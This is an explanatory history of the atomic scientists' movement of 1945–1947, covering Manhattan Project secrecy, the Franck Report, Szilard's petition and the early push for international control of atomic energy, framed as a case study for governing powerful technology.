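# The atomic scientists' movement of 1945–1947 and the push for international control

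## What were the Manhattan Project and "international control"?

From 1945 to 1947, scientists who had built the first atomic bombs campaigned to change what governments would do with them. Members of this atomic scientists' movement wanted civilians to run atomic energy in the United States. They also wanted binding international rules, or an international body, to govern atomic weapons everywhere, along with the materials and plants needed to make them. Many of their ideas entered American policy in the spring of 1946, but the talks at the United Nations had failed by the end of that year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about governing artificial intelligence, because it is one of the few times that influential people inside a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

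### The project and its secrecy

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, with Britain as a junior partner. It grew out of fear of Germany, where two chemists had split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian émigré physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might yield "extremely powerful bombs" and that the Germans were probably working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee that October (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). German scientists made almost no progress, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944.

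Research stayed modest until the end of 1941. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the government's published account, describes how the Army then took over in stages. The Corps of Engineers established a "Manhattan District" on August 13, 1942, and on September 17 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, put General Leslie Groves in complete charge of the Army's part. A small Military Policy Committee oversaw his work. Its chairman was Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, with the chemist James Conant as his alternate. From May 1943 the Army controlled the whole project, including research contracts.

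Most of the work took place at four sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago worked out how to make plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium that explodes, and Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in bulk. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and built the weapons. In April 1945, Oak Ridge had about 47,000 operators and 32,000 construction workers, Hanford had 6,500 operators, and Los Alamos had 6,100 people, according to *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945). The whole project cost about $2 billion, according to *Security and Secrecy* (2014) by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which estimates that more than 600,000 people worked on it at one time or another.

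Very few of the people who worked on the project knew what it was for. Groves compartmentalized it, allowing people only the secret information their jobs required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes the District regulations that set this rule. The regulations also told managers to divide employees into small teams and forbid each team to inspect or discuss the others' work. The Army cut up blueprints so that nobody who handled one could guess at the whole plant, and it had plant managers spread orders for raw materials over several suppliers. In June 1943 Groves, Met Lab director Arthur Compton and Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer approved a list of what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other and named the people who could share it.

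Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer started a technical colloquium there, which soon became weekly, and defended it when Groves complained. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves still barred discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, information Los Alamos badly needed.

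Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient as well as more discreet, since it kept them at their own task. Many scientists thought the opposite. Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because the people who each knew half of what was needed for a crucial inference never met. His claim can't be checked, and he was not a neutral witness. The milder complaints are stronger evidence because they came from people on good terms with the Army. Compton wanted more senior people exempted from the rules, and Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the Chicago–Los Alamos agreement was too restrictive. James Franck, the German-born physicist who led the Met Lab's best-known protest before Hiroshima, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had had to be unrelenting, but said that a great deal of talent and time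 had been wasted as a result.

Investigators found no Axis espionage against the Manhattan Project during the war, but Soviet espionage succeeded. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two scientists at Los Alamos who did not know of each other's spying, both passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow.

The rules also had a political effect, which matters more for this history than the lost months. Compartmentalization applied to Congress too, and Groves's memorandum names only seven members whom the War Department had told what the project was for. In his closing chapter, *General Summary*, Smyth conceded that military security had kept Congress and the public from debating the bomb, while the scientists had debated it vigorously among themselves. So when the news broke in August 1945, the people who had thought longest about the bomb's consequences were mostly laboratory staff under security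 rules, with no public standing and no political experience.

### From ore to bomb

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element that differ slightly in weight. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238 and 0.7 percent is uranium-235. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, creating a chain reaction. If at least a minimum amount of the right material, called the critical mass, comes together fast enough, the reaction grows out of control and the material explodes.

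Natural uranium cannot do this because it contains far too little uranium-235. The Manhattan Project solved the problem in two ways.

One was isotope separation. The two uranium isotopes are chemically alike, so the engineers at Oak Ridge had to use their small difference in weight. They pumped a gaseous uranium compound through a long series of porous membranes, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. They put a liquid uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one, so that the lighter isotope collected at the top. And they shot charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter ones curve more sharply and land in a separate receiver. Groves told Stimson that any of the three methods could work alone, but that it was best to enrich the uranium partway with the first two and finish with the magnets.

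The other way used a reactor, which people in 1945 called a pile. At Hanford, workers loaded cylinders of natural uranium into a huge block of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons down, which lets the uranium-235 sustain a controlled chain reaction, and some of the spare neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium. After about three months, the workers took the cylinders out. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can extract it chemically without sorting isotopes.

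The atomic bombs of this period used two fissile materials, uranium-235 and plutonium (documents of 1946 say "fissionable"). Once a country has enough of either, the remaining step is to design the weapon. A uranium-235 bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium needs a harder method, in which high explosives squeeze a small sphere of the metal until it is dense enough to explode.

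Anyone who wanted to stop the spread of bombs could try to control points along this route, most obviously the supply of ore. In April 1945 Groves knew of only three substantial sources: the Belgian Congo (by far the richest), northern Canada and the Colorado plateau. The American and British governments had already set about cornering the world's supply for their own benefit, well before anybody proposed that all governments control it together. They created a joint trust with $25 million to buy ore abroad, and in September 1944 they reached an agreement with Belgium over the Congo's uranium.

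In March 1946, a board of consultants to the State Department made the fullest technical case for using the ore as a control point. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, and Oppenheimer was its physicist. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) argued that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants expected prospectors to find many new deposits of both, but they argued that rich ore forms only under special geological conditions, so the areas to watch would stay limited. They needed this to hold for only a decade or two. They also saw no foreseeable prospect of sustaining fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, on earth. The United States tested a hydrogen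 bomb, which uses fusion, in 1952, but such a bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, so uranium was still necessary.

Inspectors could also monitor the plants. The Tennessee reservation covered about 59,000 acres and Hanford about 430,000, partly because the designers wanted safe distances from any town. A state could use fences and censorship to keep such places secret in wartime, but hiding them from inspectors with a right to travel would be harder.

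The problem was that the plants also had peaceful uses. A reactor that produces heat for electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described the peaceful and military development of atomic energy as "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. A country could therefore build most of a bomb program openly and with peaceful intentions, then decide late to make weapons. The consultants hoped to reduce this danger somewhat by denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with another isotope so that it can fuel a reactor but not readily make a bomb.

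### The United Nations and the veto

Any plan for international control would have to go through the United Nations, which was almost as new as the bomb. Delegates in San Francisco had drafted its Charter before Hiroshima, knowing nothing of atomic weapons, and it came into force on October 24, 1945. Every member state has a seat in the General Assembly, while the much smaller Security Council deals with peace and security. Under *Chapter V* of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council is responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments.

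In 1946 the Security Council had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A decision needed seven votes, and on anything beyond procedure those seven had to include all the permanent members, so any one of the five could veto a proposal that the other ten supported. (The United Nations enlarged the Council to fifteen members in 1965 and raised the required votes to nine.) A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain (United Nations, *Vote and Majority Required*). The Charter article that sets these voting rules also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is trying to settle that dispute peacefully. This requirement does not apply to votes on enforcement, so a permanent member could veto its own punishment. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan, would fight mainly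 over that point.

The veto rule shaped the talks before they began. In December 1945 the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow and agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). The Soviet side accepted most of the American draft but insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council in matters affecting security. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, whereas the Assembly decided by majority and most of its members leaned toward the United States.

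### Three forms of international control

"International control" was the usual phrase in the 1940s for placing atomic weapons, and the materials and plants needed to make them, under binding international rules or an international body. People used it loosely. Hansard (1945) records that on August 21, 1945, the British member of Parliament James Hudson asked the Prime Minister whether the government would seek an agreement to dismantle the bomb plants, to put all uranium under "international control", and never to make or use the weapon. His question combined at least two different policies. It helps to separate three, because they require very different things of a government.

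Under **a ban on use**, states promise not to use atomic bombs, and perhaps not to make them. Many people's first reaction to Hiroshima was to speak of "outlawing" the weapon in this way. A ban asks little of governments and involves no intrusion. But each country keeps its own plants, and its neighbors have only its word that it will comply. Lilienthal's consultants thought this worse than useless as a foundation, since a bomb works best by surprise and every government would worry about whether the others were acting in good faith.

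**Inspection of national plants.** States keep their mines, reactors and separation plants, promise to use them only for peaceful purposes, and admit international inspectors to check. The consultants began with this approach and unanimously concluded that it was not a sufficient safeguard. Some of their reasons were practical. A single diffusion plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and try to spot techniques they had never heard of. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. But the consultants' main reason was political. They thought that nations running their own dangerous plants would compete, and that the competition would create more suspicion than any police force could settle. Three hundred inspectors is not excessive for a plant of that size, so the case against inspection rests mostly on this judgment about rivalry,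 which is much harder to test.

Under **international ownership**, an international body owns or leases the uranium and thorium and runs the dangerous plants itself. Nations lose the legal right to do such work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority as the owner, and argued that without national rivalry the problem became "both hopeful and manageable". Inspectors would still be needed, but their work would be simpler because any national reactor would be a violation, whatever its purpose. However, governments would have to give the authority control over mines and power stations on their own soil, which no great power had ever done.

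### Timeline, June 1945 to August 1949

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11, 1945 | A Met Lab committee under James Franck completes the Franck Report, which warns of an arms race. |
| July 16, 1945 | The Manhattan Project tests the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. |
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| August 12, 1945 | The US government releases the Smyth Report. |
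| November 15, 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada declare jointly for international control. |
| December 1945 | The foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow agrees on a UN commission. |
| January 24, 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC. |
| March 16, 1946 | Date of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. |
| June 14, 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC. |
| June 19, 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet counterproposal. |
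| August 1, 1946 | President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the American program to a civilian commission. |
| December 31, 1946 | The UNAEC votes for a report built on the American plan; the Soviet Union abstains. |
| November 4, 1948 | The General Assembly records its concern that the talks have reached an impasse. |
| August 29, 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |

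## What did the scientists warn of before Hiroshima, and who listened?

The scientists who campaigned in public after August 1945 had been making much the same case in private for over a year. They expected other countries to build atomic bombs within a few years, and they wanted the American government to plan for that before it used one. Almost all of these warnings failed, although senior administrators got further with theirs than scientists in the laboratories did.

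### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union early

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out an early theory of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. The British told him about the bomb project when he reached England, and he then visited the American laboratories. He soon became preoccupied with what would happen after the war. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he had close friends among Soviet physicists and was certain that the wartime alliance would not last in peacetime unless conditions changed.

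Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to raise the bomb with the Soviet Union while the three countries were still allies and before anybody used it. His open letter to the United Nations, *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), quotes his memorandum of July 3, 1944, which warned that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He also thought that governments that had to work together against this danger might come to trust each other on other matters, and that early talks would do most to build that trust.

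He got his hearings. Churchill saw him in May 1944 and angrily rejected the idea, as Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, recounts. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, arranged a meeting with Roosevelt, who listened sympathetically. But when the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, that September, they sided with secrecy. Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, declined to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control, promised each other full collaboration after the war, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project.)

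A few days later Roosevelt called Vannevar Bush to the White House. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), the President was very disturbed about security and wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush also summarized what he believed Bohr was proposing: immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by Anglo-American control. Bohr wanted nearly the opposite of that last point, so the President's main adviser on the bomb did not understand the proposal the President had just turned down. Bush and Groves did agree that there was little danger of Bohr leaking information, according to a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* written the next day.

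Churchill and Roosevelt also had less of a secret to guard than they thought, because Soviet spies had already reported on the project. If they had approached Stalin, he would have learned that his allies were willing to discuss a project he already knew about.

### The Bush–Conant memorandum

Bush left the White House with worries similar to Bohr's. In another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Bush, 1944), he described telling Stimson on September 25 that Roosevelt seemed to want to hold the bomb closely with Britain and use it to control the peace of the world. Bush feared that this would drive the Soviet Union to build its own bomb in secret, and might lead to a clash perhaps twenty years later. Stimson agreed that somebody should study an international agreement but doubted he could hold the President's attention long enough. Bush offered to write something short with Conant.

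They finished it on September 30, 1944. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organization, whose staff could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military facility in the world. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that they also warned of hydrogen bombs, which would be enormously more powerful. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them, according to a 1963 newspaper report, *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*. Two of the government's most senior scientific administrators had therefore proposed a demonstration in writing eight months before the dissenters in Chicago, with whom the idea is usually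 associated.

Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt. In October, Bush tried an indirect approach. Because germ warfare was less secret than the bomb, he wrote to Conant suggesting that they propose an international organization for biologists, with regular conferences and shared public health data, to see how such a scheme might work. In *Biological Warfare*, a commentary on the letter, the historian Wellerstein (2012) finds the idea clever but too optimistic, because "an invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism". A government can run a hidden program, and some of its scientists will readily lie to their foreign colleagues.

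Wellerstein makes the same criticism of Bohr, who thought that the sudden disappearance of a country's leading physicists would give a secret program away. The criticism is fair when applied to openness alone. It is less fair to the September memorandum, which proposed inspectors who could go anywhere, or to Bohr's second memorandum, of March 1945, which would have opened every major industrial and military enterprise to international control. Neither document explained why Stalin would let inspectors in.

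Stimson gradually came to support international control. On April 25, 1945, he took the new President, Harry Truman, a memorandum warning that a nation might one day build an atomic bomb in secret and use it suddenly against a much larger one (Stimson 1945). In May he set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators, to advise on the bomb's use and on postwar policy. On June 6 he told Truman that the committee envisaged an international control body with complete power to inspect. This was close to what Bush and Conant had asked for, but Stimson attached the condition that the United States would disclose no secrets until control was in place.

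James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State, pushed the committee in the opposite direction. He wanted to stay ahead in research and production and to use the atomic monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Groves, who expected the monopoly to last twenty years, also saw a long-term advantage in it. The committee recommended both nuclear superiority and political agreement with the Soviet Union, but did not explain how a government could pursue both at once.

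### The first warnings from Chicago

Organized dissent began at the Met Lab partly because people there had time for it. They had solved their main problems by 1944, while Los Alamos was still racing to finish the weapons. Younger scientists held seminars on the bomb's consequences even though the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

The first formal product was the Jeffries Report of November 1944, titled *Prospectus on Nucleonics*. Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist at General Electric, chaired the committee that wrote it, and Franck and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi were members. Most of the report dealt with the research and industry that might follow the war. But one part, written largely by the chemist and physicist Robert Mulliken, warned that no nation could count on keeping its lead and called for an international administration with police powers. The committee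 sent the report to Compton, and it had no visible effect on policy. Franck's own report made the political argument again, more sharply, seven months later.

Szilard preferred to appeal directly to the president. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt arguing that the bomb would matter far more after the war than during it, and that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by truck and set them off later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on April 12 with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard took the memorandum to Byrnes instead and failed to persuade him. Szilard recalled that Byrnes was concerned about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary and thought an American bomb would help.

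### The Franck Report

Franck had worked on gas masks for Germany's chemical weapons program in the First World War. When Compton asked him to run the Met Lab's chemistry division, he insisted that once the bomb was ready, if no other country had built one first, he be allowed to put his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government. *James Franck* (von Hippel, 2010), by Franck's grandson, describes how the report was written. Franck wrote a first draft on June 5, 1945. The next day Compton appointed six panels to consider the postwar future and gave Franck the one on social and political questions. Its seven members included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who did most of the drafting. The panel finished the report on June 11.

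*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by arguing that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. The basic science was common knowledge. Soviet physicists had understood its implications in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years, whatever the Army did to conceal it. Monopolizing uranium ore would not help either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was very likely to find its own. Franck and his colleagues estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even.

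The committee also argued that there was no adequate defense. America's greater industry would give it more and bigger bombs, but a larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack, and a rival who felt outgunned might be more tempted to strike first. The committee calculated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy 500 square miles or more. The only protection it could see was to break up the cities, spreading out people and factories until no area of that size was worth attacking. It called the difficulties staggering, and mainly wanted readers to see the alternative to an agreement.

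That left an international agreement, which the scientists thought depended on trust. They assumed that every government would want an agreement, since Moscow and Leningrad were as vulnerable as New York. But they argued that if the United States secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and dropped it without warning, it would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted to abolish such weapons. They expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the attack.

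The scientists recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The Franck Report also argued that if the government thought international control was unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start an arms race that the United States had every reason to delay while it built up its lead. Accounts of the report often leave this out. It strengthens the argument against bombing Japan, which then holds whether or not one believes international control was achievable. It also makes the case for a demonstration weaker than its reputation suggests, because that case depends on an optimism about Soviet intentions that the committee asserted but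 did not defend.

The report also outlined ways control could work. Governments could ration uranium ore, which would be simple but would rule out atomic power, or they could allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium mined. They might also agree to denature fissile material. The committee insisted on "actual and efficient controls", because no country could risk its existence by trusting others to keep an agreement.

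Compton, his deputy and Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. Von Hippel writes that Stimson was out of town, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says an aide falsely told Franck so. Stimson may never have read the report. Compton's cover note complained that the committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb might save, but the committee had mentioned them and argued that the loss of international confidence might outweigh them. The report also came after the Interim Committee had agreed, on June 1, that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible.

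### The scientific panel's reply

The Interim Committee had its own panel of four scientists: Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence. On June 16 they answered in a two-page report, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They reported that their fellow scientists were divided, but concluded that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

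The panel's reply did not dispute most of the Franck Report's argument. It did not claim that the monopoly would last, that the country could defend itself, or that there would be no arms race. It did disagree about the demonstration, but it was largely answering a different question. The Interim Committee had asked whether a demonstration could end the war, while Franck's committee had asked what kind of first use would leave the best chance of an agreement. Franck thought the war was nearly won. A test on a barren island might have reassured the Soviet Union even if it did not persuade Japan to surrender.

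The panel did answer Franck's argument directly on one point. Some scientists believed that using the bomb would improve international prospects, and the panel leaned toward their view. It did not explain why, but the physicist Edward Teller did in a July 2 letter to Szilard, collected in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. Teller wrote that people had to be convinced the next war would be fatal, and that for this "actual combat use might even be the best thing". Without any evidence about how Stalin would react, supporters of using the bomb expected it to frighten governments into cooperating, while Franck's side expected it to frighten them into arming.

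The panel agreed with Franck and Bohr that the United States should not surprise its allies with the bomb. It recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China beforehand and inviting their suggestions. On June 21 the Interim Committee reaffirmed that the military should use the bomb without warning, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, but it also advised Truman to mention the weapon to Stalin. The government came closest to following Bohr's advice at the Potsdam conference on July 24, when Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or propose talks.

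One official, Ralph Bard, did object to the decision on warning. Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, argued in his *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (Bard, 1945) that Japan should have two or three days' notice, and that its government might be looking for a chance to surrender. But even he objected only to the manner of the attack. The Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* states that "no responsible official even questioned" that the United States would use the bomb if it had one.

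### The July poll and Szilard's petition

Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. They could write to Washington or go there, but they never got a reaction. Szilard decided they should at least put their moral objections on record, and in early July he began circulating a petition to Truman. The petition divided the Met Lab, and on July 12 its director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists. He asked which of five procedures for using any new weapons against Japan came closest to their own choice.

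| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use them in the way most effective, militarily, at bringing a prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
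| Make a public experimental demonstration, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Either side could quote these results, because about 83 percent chose some kind of demonstration first and 87 percent accepted full military use in the end. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," was ambiguous. It could mean a bomb over an empty bay or a bomb on a naval base, and a respondent who pictured a naval base was close to the government's own position. The poll covered only Chicago, the most skeptical site, but it does show that even there only a minority opposed using the bomb outright.

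The final version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. It also asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. The petition was therefore less absolute than its reputation suggests. Szilard warned that the first nation to use the bomb might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", whereas Franck's committee had argued from national interest.

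All 70 signers of Szilard's petition, including Szilard himself, worked at the Met Lab in Chicago, though some summaries divide them between Chicago and Oak Ridge. The confusion probably comes from a second count, by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which gives 69 signatures at Chicago and another 67 at Oak Ridge. The Chicago figures agree if the museum's count leaves out Szilard. No one at Los Alamos signed. Szilard had asked Teller to circulate the petition there, but Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who told him scientists should leave the matter to Washington.

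Szilard sent the petition through official channels, but neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. Groves, meanwhile, was looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the security rules. He wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, who replied that Szilard's security had been good "to the point of brusqueness". The government began to declassify the petition only in 1957, and the full text first appeared in print in 1963.

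### What the censors cut

The Franck Report came out much sooner. Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it in January 1946 and published it that May in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine he edited. The Manhattan Project's censors first required eight changes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that some of the changes had a technical motive. The censors removed references to thorium, probably because Groves was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. Where the report called the bomb "a million times" more destructive than a rocket bomb, they changed the figure to "a thousand times", probably because the larger number hinted at the hydrogen bomb.

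Other cuts protected no secrets. The censors deleted the sentence warning that an unannounced attack on Japan might "destroy all our chances of success" in reaching an agreement. They also removed the closing plea to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range national policy, and softened a remark that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians". Somebody had typed over one sentence and inked it out so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original in the National Archives in 2014. It appears to express a fear that early, unannounced use would make other nations see the United States "as a nascent Germany", though he is not certain of the word "nascent". He concludes that the motives were mostly political, since at the time Congress was debating domestic control of atomic energy and the State Department's consultants were writing their plan for international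 control.

Some other differences between the texts are not on the censors' list, and they make the committee look more farsighted than it was. The original placed a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the published text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), places it "at present". The published text also omits the original's doubt that the first bombs would be enough to break Japan's will or ability to resist. It is unclear who made these changes.

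### Which forecasts came true

The scientists were right that the American monopoly would be short. Franck's committee estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and Bush and Conant had estimated the same for the Soviet Union. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The scientists were also right that the Soviet Union would find enough uranium.

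The committee expected a rival to match the United States much sooner than one did, at least in numbers of weapons. In 1956, by von Hippel's figures, the United States had between 4,000 and 5,000 fission bombs and the Soviet Union about a tenth as many. The American stockpile had passed 30,000 warheads by the mid-1960s, and the Soviet Union took another two decades to reach that level. But the committee underestimated how soon the bomb itself would become more powerful, since the explosive power it expected in ten years was reached eight weeks later, over Nagasaki.

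The Franck Report's reasoning about defense has held up less well, because it greatly underestimated deterrence. The report argued that fear of retaliation would not reliably prevent an attack, and that only an international agreement or the dispersal of cities could. The United States got no agreement and did not disperse its cities, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though luck may explain part of this.

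Franck's warning that a surprise attack would lead to an arms race was the forecast that mattered most to the argument, and it is also the hardest to assess. An arms race did follow, and von Hippel notes that Stalin gave his bomb program high priority only after Hiroshima. It is less clear whether a demonstration would have prevented the race. Von Hippel also cites the historian David Holloway, who argues that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. A demonstration would have proved to him just as well as Hiroshima did that the bomb worked.

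The committee wrongly doubted that Americans who understood the bomb would support their country being the first to use it on civilians. In December 1945, a *Fortune* survey found that more than three-quarters of Americans approved of the bombings.

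## How did the scientists organize after Hiroshima?

Before Hiroshima, organized dissent had come mainly from the Met Lab, though scientists at Oak Ridge had petitioned too. By the end of October 1945, scientists at every major Manhattan Project laboratory had formed associations and sent people to Washington to create a national one. They could now say publicly what they had worked on, and they no longer had to argue against using a weapon that might end the war.

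The standard history is *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) by Alice Kimball Smith, who taught school at Los Alamos during the war and knew many of the people she wrote about. Drueding relies heavily on Smith's history in *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004) but complains that Smith is uncritical of everyone in the book.

### The site associations

Scientists at Los Alamos organized early. Higinbotham and Schletter's *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* draws on the memoirs of William Higinbotham, a physicist who ran an electronics group there. He remembered few discussions of the bomb's implications before August 1945. He had heard Bohr talk about them in Oppenheimer's living room, but Bohr spoke so softly that Higinbotham could hardly follow. The public reaction to Hiroshima stirred people up. Groves was asserting that the Soviet Union would need fifteen years to build a bomb, and congressmen were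 asking scientists to design a defense.

About sixty people met on August 20. They agreed to form an organization and discussed whether it should address scientists' welfare as well as the social effects of atomic energy. An invitation three days later still referred broadly to "progressive scientists" and the interests of humanity. But before the next meeting, on August 30, the organizers had settled on international control as their only issue. About 500 people came and voted overwhelmingly to found the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. Higinbotham was surprised to become its chairman. He later attributed this to being a "team worker" without the strong beliefs of someone like Szilard.

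The Met Lab's scientists founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago on September 26, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records, 1945-1955*. Anyone who had done scientific work on the bomb, at any site, could join. The members included Franck, Szilard, Seaborg and Mulliken, along with Farrington Daniels, who had run the July poll. Under its constitution of October 30, the group was to work out what scientists thought and what their responsibilities were, and to educate the public.

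The American Institute of Physics estimates that about 200 people, or 90 percent of the laboratory's scientists, joined the Chicago group. Only 70 had signed Szilard's petition in July, when signing meant opposing the government's probable plans in the middle of a war. To join the group in September, scientists only had to believe that they should speak up about the bomb.

Oak Ridge had several groups because its workforce was mixed. Researchers at its Clinton Laboratories had one association, and production scientists and engineers had their own. They merged in June 1946 as the Association of Oak Ridge Engineers and Scientists, according to UC San Diego's *Elwin H. Covey. Association of Oak Ridge Engineers and Scientists Files*. The Clinton group's starting date is less clear. A recollection published by Indiana University dates it to 1944 or early 1945, but Drueding dates the formal organizations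 to the period after the bombings. She also writes that people at Clinton had been worrying about the postwar world for three years, so the earlier date may refer to informal discussions.

New York had an Association of Manhattan Project Scientists and an Association of New York Scientists, both of which appear in the American Institute of Physics' *University of Chicago collection of atomic scientists' printed and near-print material, 1945-1952*. The movement soon spread beyond the project's sites, and in late 1945 staff at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formed the Association of Cambridge Scientists.

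### The Federation

For two months after Hiroshima, the new groups said very little in public. Szilard wrote that the War Department had asked them to exercise "the greatest possible reserve". Drueding traces the request to Groves and thinks it probably reached the scientists through laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer and Compton. The silence ended in October, when Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which many of the scientists believed would put atomic research under military control. By October 15 several of them were working from the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington, and by October 31 representatives of all the major laboratories had come there to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists.

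Sources disagree about the Federation's first months, mainly because it changed its name. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Higinbotham became chairman on November 1, 1945, but he remembered being elected in January 1946. That month, the organization opened to scientists who had not worked on the bomb and became the Federation of American Scientists. SNAC's archive catalogue entry, *Federation of American Scientists*, describes it as a federation of seven associations.

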